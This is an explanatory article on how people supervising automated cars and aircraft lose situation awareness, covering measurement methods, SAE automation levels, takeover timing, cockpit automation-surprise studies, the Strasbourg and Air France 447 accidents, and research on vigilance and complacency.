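# Loss of situation awareness in automated driving, and the research on automation surprise

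## What does it mean for an operator to lose situation awareness?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what is about to happen. People who supervise an automated system, such as an airliner's autopilot, a power station or a car that steers itself, tend to lose some of that understanding, and they need time to rebuild it when they have to take back control. The research began in aviation and later spread to driving, where the supervisors are ordinary members of the public.

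A driver is reading a novel on a tablet while her car drives itself along a motorway at 110 km/h. A chime sounds and a message appears on the dashboard. This is a takeover request, the car's signal for the driver to resume control. Roadworks close her lane some 300 metres ahead, about ten seconds away at that speed, and a van is coming up fast in the lane she would have to move into. She can put her hands on the wheel almost at once, but she has been reading for the last twenty minutes and doesn't know the van is there.

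Most researchers use the definition from Mica Endsley, an American specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, she divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. For the driver with the novel, perception means seeing the cones, the van in the mirror and her own speed. Comprehension means realising that her lane is about to end and that the van is gaining on her. Projection means foreseeing that the van will be alongside in about four seconds, and that if she slows down now, it will pass and leave a gap behind it.

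Each level of situation awareness depends on the one below, but reaching one level doesn't guarantee reaching the next. A driver may see a van clearly and fail to notice that it is getting closer. Loss of situation awareness is therefore usually partial, and a driver who has lost only the upper levels may feel fully informed.

The relevant elements include the machine itself. Endsley's list for pilots covers the automation's settings as well as terrain, weather, and fuel. Researchers use the term mode awareness for knowing which mode the automation is in, what its target is, and what it will do next. Drivers need some of this awareness too, such as knowing whether the car will keep steering if they touch the brake.

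### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe situation awareness directly, and some researchers doubt that the term names one distinct thing in the mind. As a result, researchers have developed many tools to measure it. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) counted 38 instruments across 14 systematic reviews, which together covered at least 477 studies.

The measure of situation awareness with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. A researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions, such as whether there was a vehicle in the next lane, whether it was faster than the participant's, and whether the participant could have changed lanes three seconds later. The researcher then scores the answers against those of experts who know the whole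 situation. Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per run, three to six minutes apart, with no freezes in the first three minutes and ten to fifteen questions at each.

Researchers usually test such a tool by checking whether it detects a difference in awareness where theory predicts one. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that followed the procedure as designed. These are good figures, though the test assumes that the theory was right each time. The evidence for SAGAT's validity also comes from only two reviews. Moens and colleagues flag this as a possible problem of independence, although the reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different teams.

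SAGAT can miss a good deal in a takeover because it gives a snapshot, while a driver's awareness after a takeover request changes from one second to the next. To trace the recovery, a researcher has to stop different runs at different delays and combine the results. The questions may also prompt a participant to recall something that would have played no part in her driving. Choosing the questions requires judgement, even though scoring the answers does not. SAGAT also can't be used on a real motorway, where the traffic can't be frozen. A related method asks questions while the task continues, but participants can then look up the answer before giving it, and the method detected the expected differences in only 64 per cent of studies.

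It is much cheaper to ask people how aware they were. In the most popular self-rating, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants answer ten questions after the run, each on a scale that can run from 1 to 7. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the scoring rule:

SART score = U − (D − S)

Here U is the sum of three ratings of understanding, D the sum of three ratings of how much attention the situation demanded, and S the sum of four ratings of how much attention the person could supply. If the driver's ratings total 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply, her score is 15 − (12 − 18), or 21. If she had never noticed the van, the road would have seemed simpler to her, and she might have rated demand at 6. Missing the van would then have raised her score to 27.

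That example is made up, but most of the studies that compared SART with question-based measures found no significant correlation between them. Moens and colleagues report that self-ratings seem to track confidence and workload, and that people whose run ended well tend to rate their awareness higher afterwards. Confidence is different from awareness, but it is still worth measuring because an overconfident driver may not check the mirror.

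Two other methods don't require asking the driver questions. One is eye tracking, which continuously records where a driver looks without interrupting her. It also works outside the laboratory, though less reliably. Eye tracking provides evidence only about perception, and a driver can look at the van without taking in anything about its speed. In one of the reviews that Moens and colleagues cover, ten studies compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation with any eye measure.

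Some teams now use machine learning to try to estimate situation awareness in real time from gaze and body signals. Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, recorded eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance in a driving simulator, with usable data from 44 people. Their model's estimates correlated at 0.78 with the drivers' own ratings of their awareness, given every 30 seconds on a scale from 0 to 3. Because the model was trained with these ratings as the true values, it also learns the errors drivers make in judging their own awareness.

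The other indirect route is to measure performance, such as how quickly the driver braked, how hard she swerved and whether she hit anything. Most driving studies record this because simulators log it automatically, but it is an imperfect stand-in for awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. The driver with the novel might brake hard at the sight of the cones and stop safely without knowing about the van, while a driver who understood everything might still have too little road left to stop.

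### Who has to watch the road

In supervisory control, a machine does the work from moment to moment while a person oversees it and steps in when necessary. Endsley places it ninth on a ten-level scale from manual control to full automation. At this level, the computer generates the options, chooses one and carries it out, leaving the human a share of the monitoring. At the tenth level, the computer does all the monitoring too. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe the same shift in cars, where the driver goes from actively controlling the car to supervising some functions and perhaps still performing others.

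How much a driver must supervise the car depends on its level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines the commonly used scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Most problems with situation awareness arise at Levels 2 and 3.

In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In a chart for the public, SAE (2021) tells people using such features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates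 its levels of driving automation*, the driver may get at least a few seconds to prepare. If she does not respond, the car may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it slows or stops by itself, for example by halting in its lane.

So the driver reading the novel is doing nothing wrong at Level 3, but at Level 2 she is failing to do her job. SAE International states that a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver, because the standard assigns roles by how the feature is designed, not by how the person behaves. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. One car may have both Level 2 and Level 3 features, so the duty to watch the road can return in the middle of a journey, and a driver who has lost track of the mode may not know that it has.

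A role on paper says little about what a driver is actually doing, and for that researchers talk about "the loop". The word probably comes from control engineering, where a controller senses a change, responds, and senses the result. Writers on automated driving used "out of the loop" loosely for years. Some meant a driver with her hands off the wheel, and others meant a driver whose mind was elsewhere. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, set out to fix the meaning, on behalf of a working group of academics and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan. They separate physical control from monitoring:

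- A driver is in the loop when she controls the car physically and monitors the driving situation.
- She is on the loop when the automation has physical control but she still monitors the situation.
- She is out of the loop when she does neither. The definition also covers someone who is steering by hand but not monitoring, such as a daydreamer in an ordinary car.

Partial automation requires the driver to be on the loop, while conditional automation lets her drop out of it on purpose but depends on her coming back. Merat and colleagues regard the three conditions as regions on a continuum, since a driver can monitor more or less well, and a steering system that keeps some force in the wheel can leave her partly in control.

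For Merat and colleagues, monitoring covers the automation's behaviour as well as the traffic, and the driver has to understand how the situation will develop, not just pay attention to it. This requires all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. A driver who watches the road while thinking about something else is out of the loop, and an eye-tracking system would have difficulty detecting this. Conditional automation depends on the extent to which drivers can safely go straight from out of the loop to in it, without a period of monitoring in between. Merat and colleagues leave this question open and call for more studies.

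### The handover as a timeline

Control returns to the driver in a sequence of steps, and much confusion in the research comes from people timing different parts of that sequence. The table shows these steps for the driver with the novel. The times are invented to show how the terms fit together.

| Moment | In the example | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | The chime sounds | 0 s |
| Gaze to road | She looks up from the tablet | 0.8 s |
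| Hands on wheel | She takes hold, but does not yet steer | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate input | She brakes gently | 3.5 s |
| Stable control | She holds a steady speed and position | 8 s |
| System limit | The lane closes, at the car's original speed | 10 s |

Takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate steering, braking or other control input, so here it is 3.5 seconds. The time budget runs from the request until the automation reaches its limit or the car reaches the hazard, so here it is 10 seconds. That leaves her 6.5 seconds for the manoeuvre. Takeover quality describes how safely and smoothly she handles the car once she has resumed control. A short takeover time does not ensure good takeover quality, since a driver can respond quickly by wrenching the wheel.

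Even takeover time has had more than one meaning. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, note that the international standard ends the interval at "the start of manual driving", which researchers read in two ways. Some end it when the driver is physically ready, with her hands back on the wheel. Others end it at her first conscious input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. The same driver's takeover time would be 1.8 seconds in one study and 3.5 seconds in another.

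Liang and colleagues choose the later moment, partly because the time to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios and looks more like a reflex. That seems the better choice, but 2 degrees of steering may not be "conscious", since a startled driver can easily turn the wheel that far before deciding anything.

The table has no row for the moment when the driver understands the traffic, because no sensor in the car detects it. That moment might come before her first input or well after. At 3.5 seconds she may be braking for the cones and still be unaware of the van. A study that recorded only takeover time would count her as back in control.

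In a silent failure, the automation can no longer handle the situation but does not alert the driver. Merat and Louw give the hypothetical example of a car that can no longer detect the lane markings. Takeover time then starts at the critical event, and the driver has to discover that they need to take over.

An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. According to Endsley, a flight crew that does not understand its automation typically asks "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?"

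## What did studies of airline cockpits find about automation surprise?

Earl Wiener, an American researcher who surveyed airline pilots in the 1980s, often said that pilots of highly automated aircraft most often ask three questions: the two that Endsley reports, and "what will it do next?" In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Much of the later research on automation surprise builds on the studies they did there for NASA.

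Pilots began asking these questions in the airliners of the 1980s, such as the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A320. Screens replaced many of the dials in these aircraft, and a set of computers called the flight management system could fly almost the whole route. A pilot could enter a complete flight path with altitudes and speeds, or set a single target, such as a heading, on a panel under the windscreen. Each way of flying is called a mode, and there are many. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods of changing altitude alone.

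Some modes also change without a pilot's command. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding level. It also switches modes to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too steep a climb and the airspeed drifts out of range, the system switches out of the mode the pilot chose, and the rate of climb can change sharply. Remembering the last command was usually enough to know which mode a simpler autopilot was in, but it wasn't enough in these aircraft.

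Wiener found that about 55 per cent of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and got similar results. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply, but their accounts are still useful. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control levelled them off at 29,000, and they never corrected the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where they should have started down, the aircraft did not descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why.

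### Twenty pilots in a simulator

A survey can only collect the problems that pilots know they have. To find the others, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and the other six were about to finish their training for it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind, introduced failures and took notes. The scenario included probes, which were tasks, failures and questions aimed at the weak points that the earlier studies had found.

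Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. Pilots had more trouble in rare situations that left little time to respond.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots, about 75 km/h. During the takeoff roll, the 737-300's autothrottle drives the thrust levers forward to a target called N1, the engine speed that gives takeoff thrust. It does this until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, when it enters a mode called throttle hold, in which the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them. Pulling the levers back at 70 knots therefore works as expected, but at 40 knots the autothrottle will push them forward again while the pilot is trying to stop, unless the pilot disconnects it.

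Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake manually, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would also disconnect it, three realised they had missed this step, and two were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back, just in case. The other four pilots had disconnected it straight away, but one of them thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

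Of the 20 pilots, 16 (80 per cent) would have let the thrust return. Thirteen of them did not understand how the autothrottle controls thrust during takeoff, and they make up the 65 per cent that the study also gives for this probe. The other three (15 per cent) could describe the autothrottle's modes correctly but failed to use that knowledge when they needed it, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

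Three other probes tested the approach to landing:

- The go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away, becomes available below 2,000 feet. Five of the 20 knew this. Eight knew that it depended on a height but not which, three thought it came on when the aircraft picked up the glideslope (the radio beam that marks the correct angle of descent), and four had no idea.
- Once the aircraft has locked on to its landing beams, there are only three ways to leave approach mode, and a pilot might need one quickly if a controller orders a turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots could name all of them. Seven could name none, and another seven mixed at least one method that works with at least one that doesn't. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button a second time would do it.
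- At about 3,000 feet the glideslope signal failed. The glideslope pointer and the guidance bars vanished from the main display, and the aircraft carried on descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display. Only 54 per cent could explain the consequences, and only 15 per cent knew how a failure below 1,500 feet would differ. (These percentages can't come from 20 pilots. They would fit 13, so some pilots probably did not get this probe.)

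No pilot aborted a takeoff in the study, so that result shows only what pilots knew to do. They might have acted differently with the levers moving under their hands. The sample was also small, and all the pilots were volunteers. Some gaps in knowledge matter more than others. A pilot could fly safely for years without knowing the exact height at which the go-around mode becomes available, but omitting the autothrottle step could put an aircraft off the end of a runway.

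The more worrying result may be that pilots didn't know what gaps they had in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Line experience helped less than one might expect, as experienced pilots and trainees differed greatly on only three of the tasks. But experienced pilots were much better at remembering to engage a mode after entering a new target. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. When a pilot forgot, the aircraft did not act on the new target.

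### Why pilots lose track of the mode

Sarter and Woods trace these problems to pilots' faulty mental models of how the automation works and to opaque displays. Cockpits show the active modes as short labels scattered over several screens, and the pilot has to work out from them what the aircraft will do. Each cause makes the other worse, because a pilot who gets poor feedback has little chance to discover that their mental model is wrong.

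Mode errors had also changed. Psychologists first studied them in devices such as word processors, where the same command does different things in different modes. Those are errors of commission, in which nothing goes wrong until the user acts. A flight management system can carry out a long sequence of actions by itself, so a pilot can also make an error of omission by failing to notice a change and step in. This is harder to catch, since there may be no recent action to make the pilot suspicious.

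An Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after entering a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft ignores any altitude limits in its programmed route. Sarter and Woods list three ways to enter this mode. One is to select a lower altitude while the aircraft is levelling off at its previous target, which it starts to do within 200 feet of that target. The Bangalore pilot apparently didn't know he was within that range, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

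By 1998 the same two researchers had also studied pilots of the A320. Woods and Sarter (1998) bring this work together in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* and report that crews seldom discover a misunderstanding from the mode displays. Crews usually notice that the aircraft is doing something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Discovering the problem this way is more dangerous at low altitude.

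Woods and Sarter find the risk of automation surprise greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the machine gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. A missed label alone does not produce a surprise, because a crew with a good enough model can anticipate a change that the display barely marks.

### Strasbourg, 1992

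On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 with 96 people on board was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned a different approach and had to change it late. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the captain briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, the aircraft would have descended at roughly 800 feet per minute at that angle, but it descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

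The autopilot panel used one knob and one small window for both flight path angle and vertical speed. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the window left off the last two zeros. A single button switched between the two modes and also changed how the pilot steered, by heading in vertical speed mode and by track over the ground in flight path angle mode. The captain had been steering by heading to follow the controller's turn instructions, so the panel would have been in vertical speed mode unless he pressed the button before setting the descent.

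The descent lasted about 45 seconds. Both pilots were busy correcting to the right to line the aircraft up with the runway. After about 30 seconds the captain said they needed to watch the descent, but neither pilot stopped it. The aircraft struck a wooded mountainside at 2,620 feet, and 87 people died.

The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) considered a mix-up of the two modes probable. It found an autopilot fault very unlikely but could not rule one out, so it is not certain that the captain made this mistake. The mix-up would have been an error of commission. Failing to notice it in the 45 seconds that followed would have been an error of omission, since a glance at the vertical speed would have revealed it.

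The captain also had only 162 hours on the A320. The two pilots had never flown together, spoke little, and left out several callouts that the procedures required. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, partly because earlier versions had given too many false alarms. Its training emphasized system knowledge, emergencies and precision approaches more than ordinary use of the automation. The Commission of Investigation observed that accidents in this generation of aircraft seemed to come more from misuse of working systems than from serious technical failures.

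In the chapter *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission acknowledged the crew's poor cross-checking but thought such lapses could recur "whatever the level of training may be". It also thought the design of the control encouraged a potentially fatal confusion, and asked for an unambiguous display. Airbus later added two zeros, so the same setting reads "-3300" instead of "-33".

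### Air France 447, 2009

The crew at Strasbourg misunderstood automation that was still flying the aircraft. On Air France flight 447, the automation stopped and left the crew with an aircraft they didn't understand. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on flight 447 in 2012.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also reverted to a backup mode without the normal protection against a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

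One co-pilot took control within seconds and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid speed readings had returned within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, but the crew never recognised the stall, even though a warning had sounded continuously for almost a minute. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

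This handover was excellent as measured by takeover time. The pilot knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, said so, and moved the controls. But he did not understand the aircraft's state, and he had to act before he could work it out. The BEA attributed his excessive inputs partly to startle and partly to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

Surprise and startle are easily confused, but either can happen without the other. Landman (2017) describes surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected, and startle as a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. The Bangalore crew were surprised gradually, without being startled, while an autopilot that disconnects at night in turbulence can cause both at once. A startled pilot has to work out what has happened while still recovering from the physical reaction.

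### How often it happens

Accidents like these are very rare, but de Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three surprises a year. The typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every hundred flights. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots who had less flying experience, used more complex modes or worked duty periods of over eight hours.

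These figures depend on memory and leave out every misunderstanding the pilots never noticed. The true number of mismatches between pilot and automation must be higher, but nobody can tell from a questionnaire how much higher.

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the FAA by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, reviewed accident reports. Mode selection errors featured in 27 per cent of the accidents. In more than half, investigators had found the pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over. More than 60 per cent involved manual flying errors, some of them after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected, and in some cases the crew had not noticed the disconnection.

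Because these shares come from a selected set of accidents, they can't measure how often a mode error leads to a crash. They also leave out the accidents that automation prevented, which the group believes to be many. The group also examined observers' notes from normal flights and found that calling out and cross-checking each mode change, as many airlines require, did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided it had worked out in advance what a mode would do. This fits the simulator results, in which pilots struggled to predict the next mode.

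Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots written descriptions of odd behaviour by properly working automation and asked them to explain the cause. In the 178 usable questionnaires, the share of pilots who gave only sound explanations ranged from 83 per cent, for an aircraft that overshot a turn on to its landing beam, to 21 per cent, for one that missed the altitude limits in a programmed descent. A human pilot could overshoot the turn for the same reasons, whereas the descent depends on calculations that the cockpit doesn't show. About half the pilots correctly explained a scenario like the one at Bangalore, in which a new altitude was selected while the aircraft was levelling off. Neither years of flying nor hours in automated aircraft predicted which pilots would explain the scenarios well.

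Experienced pilots seem to encounter fewer surprises without understanding the automation any better, probably because they learn which modes to avoid. Sarter and Woods found that pilots become fluent in a small set of modes and stick to them. That works until a rare event forces them to use other modes, and by then they may have years of smooth flights as evidence that they know the system.

### Who or what fails in a surprise?

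Woods and Sarter treat an automation surprise as a breakdown in coordination between people and machine. They reject both the view of manufacturers, who have tended to blame pilots on the grounds that the equipment performed as designed, and that of critics, who have blamed the equipment and called for less automation. On their view it makes little sense to ask which failed, because a label that is clear to someone who knows what is coming may be useless to someone who doesn't. They also warn that hindsight makes it easy to pick out the one reading that would have saved everybody, which the crew had to find among all the others.

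de Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tried to settle part of the argument with data from the Dutch survey. They compared a theory that stresses complacency, in which people trust the automation too much and stop checking it, with one in which people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large. If complacency were to blame, they reasoned, a surprise should sharply reduce trust, and an alarm or a colleague should often be the one to discover it. In fact 59 per cent of pilots reported no loss of trust, and 89 per cent had noticed the problem themselves. De Boer and Dekker concluded that surprises come from complex systems and interfaces, and rarely from individual underperformance.

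This test of complacency is weaker than it looks, because pilots can report only the surprises that somebody noticed, and complacency would do most of its harm in the ones that went unnoticed. The pilots' answers about causes are also hard to interpret. They blamed a system malfunction for 63 per cent of the 180 surprises. De Boer and Dekker take this to mean that the pilots had misunderstood a working system, since certified aircraft systems seldom fail. That may well be right, but if pilots are so often wrong about the cause, their answers are poor evidence against complacency too. The paper also makes excessive trust look rarer than it was, because its figure of 12 per cent is a share of all 315 causes that pilots named. The 38 mentions of excessive trust amount to 21 per cent of the surprises.

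The coordination view fits the accidents best. At Strasbourg, a careful crew might have caught the error and a better display window might have prevented it, so neither explains the accident alone. But the coordination view is too general to show what should change. Mauro and colleagues argue that the automation can't be much simpler because its job is complicated, and that airlines should teach pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues and what it will do on reaching or missing that target. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group wants better training in the near term, but in the longer term it wants manufacturers to reduce the number and complexity of modes and make changes between them easier to see. Design changes have a clear advantage because they still work when the crew is tired or distracted. The extra zeros on the A320's panel help every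 pilot who sets a descent, whether or not they know about the Strasbourg accident.

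## Why does automation reduce an operator's awareness?

Pilots lose track of modes partly because their aircraft have so many, but people who supervise chemical plants and power stations also lose track of what is going on, as do drivers whose cars have only a few modes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both are difficult for someone who no longer runs the process.

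### What the person in control knows

An operator who runs a plant by hand keeps in mind the latest readings, her predictions (such as when a tank will be full), the decisions she has made and what she means to do next. Bainbridge called this working storage. It takes time to build, so operators of manual plants, Bainbridge noted, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

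Drivers also have working storage. After ten minutes at the wheel, a driver may have decided to pass the lorry ahead once a white car has gone by, and may remember a motorcycle that is no longer visible in the mirror but must still be close. The woman reading a novel has none of this when the chime sounds. She can see the cones by looking up, but she can't judge from one glance how fast the van is gaining.

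The early arrivals are only an observation, and some operators may have come in early to talk to the outgoing shift. A driver should need much less than a quarter of an hour, because a road has far fewer variables than a refinery. But if Bainbridge is right, even a driver with fast reflexes needs some time to catch up.

Taking over also requires skill with the controls. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Fine control and timing fade without use, and Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. If the output then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was misjudged. The operator is also likely to take over because something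 has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Knowledge of how the process works fades in the same way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack that experience. People who learn to drive in cars that do most of the driving could lack it too. But skill decay can explain little of the trouble experienced drivers have in a simulator after half an hour of automation, because driving skills don't fade that quickly.

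A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine's work. The computer may weigh more variables than she can, and faster, so she can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." This applies less to cars, because most drivers can tell that a car is heading for a barrier if they are looking, though they find it harder to keep looking.

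An alarm can take over some of the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which only one person on board survived. The crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They had not checked the settings themselves, and the warning system they relied on to catch the mistake failed.

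Bainbridge thought the speed of a failure should determine whether the operator or an automatic system handles it. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, she can take over. If it fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When a failure is slower than that but still leaves too little time to work out the problem, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are second nature. A driver with ten seconds to take over is much closer to the fast end of this range, and few drivers have practised a takeover.

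### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring drew on the work of Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied radar operators in the 1940s. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more of these as the session went on. Psychologists call this growing failure to detect rare events the vigilance decrement.

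Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Later research differs somewhat. According to McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off over the next 30 to 90, so people still detect things, but less well than at the start.

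Vigilance is most likely to decline when a task is long and undemanding and the events to watch for are rare. Supervising an automated car on a quiet motorway broadly fits this description. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply as the drive progressed, and they reacted more slowly to those they did detect.

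*Warning: automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (Rice University, 2019) reports a similar result from a second experiment, with 60 licensed drivers. The researchers told the drivers they would not need the steering wheel or pedals and asked them to monitor the road. The drivers often missed hazards that the automation had missed, and they missed more the longer they rode.

Everyone in the 2018 experiment used automation, so it can't show how much detection would have fallen in 40 minutes of manual driving, which also makes drivers tired and bored. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on vigilance in automated driving, and only half of them included a manual drive for comparison. Overall, though, they report that drivers respond to critical events more slowly after longer periods of automation, and more slowly than when driving manually.

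Researchers disagree about why attention fails. McWilliams and Ward attribute it to underload, in which a task demands so little that people disengage or think about something else. Drivers often report a lower workload after automated driving than after manual driving. In one of the studies they review, drivers' ratings of their own engagement fell further over a trip when they used automation. But Greenlee and colleagues found that participants rated monitoring as demanding and stressful, which suggests that sustained monitoring wears people out.

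The two accounts may apply to different drivers. Greenlee and colleagues explicitly told people to search for hazards, while a driver with nothing to do may not search at all. An extra task might therefore make a bored driver more alert, but it would add to the workload of a driver who is already working hard to watch the road.

### Checking less because the machine seems predictable

A driver can be wide awake and still not check what the car is doing. Researchers call it complacency when someone checks an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman led the experiments that first measured its effect on performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a simple flight simulation in which 24 adults simultaneously kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised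 a computer that monitored four gauges.

Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a fault moved a pointer on one of the gauges off centre. The computer usually detected the fault and reset the pointer. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The researchers told all the participants that the computer was not completely reliable.

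In the first ten-minute block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. In all eleven later blocks, the variable group caught more. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automation, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant group improved but did not catch up, although both groups had been about equally good at finding faults manually before the experiment.

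Within the constant group, people whose computer missed seven faults every ten minutes were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. This is difficult to explain as a vigilance decrement, because more frequent failures should have kept people more alert. People appear to have formed an early impression of the computer and stopped revising it when its behaviour did not change. However, each subgroup had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

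Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported on 40 people across two experiments. The gap in failure detection between constant and variable automation appeared after about 20 minutes. People missed the computer's failures when they had other work to do, but detected them very well when supervising the gauges was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

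This suggests that complacency is more a way of dividing attention than a form of laziness. The researchers had told participants in the 1992 experiment to focus on the two manual tasks because the computer would handle the gauges. Giving the gauges little attention may have been sensible for participants whose computer caught 14 of 16 faults, but it is harder to defend for those whose computer caught only 9. The experiment recorded which failures participants detected but not how often they looked at the gauges, so too little checking is a likely cause of the missed failures but was not measured.

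The word "complacency" also implies that the operator is at fault. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to their field's habit of treating people as unreliable components. They argue that systems work only because people constantly adapt to situations the designers did not foresee. Their objection is useful here because the same kind of person caught most of the failures with one computer and few with another, although the missed failures are still just as dangerous.

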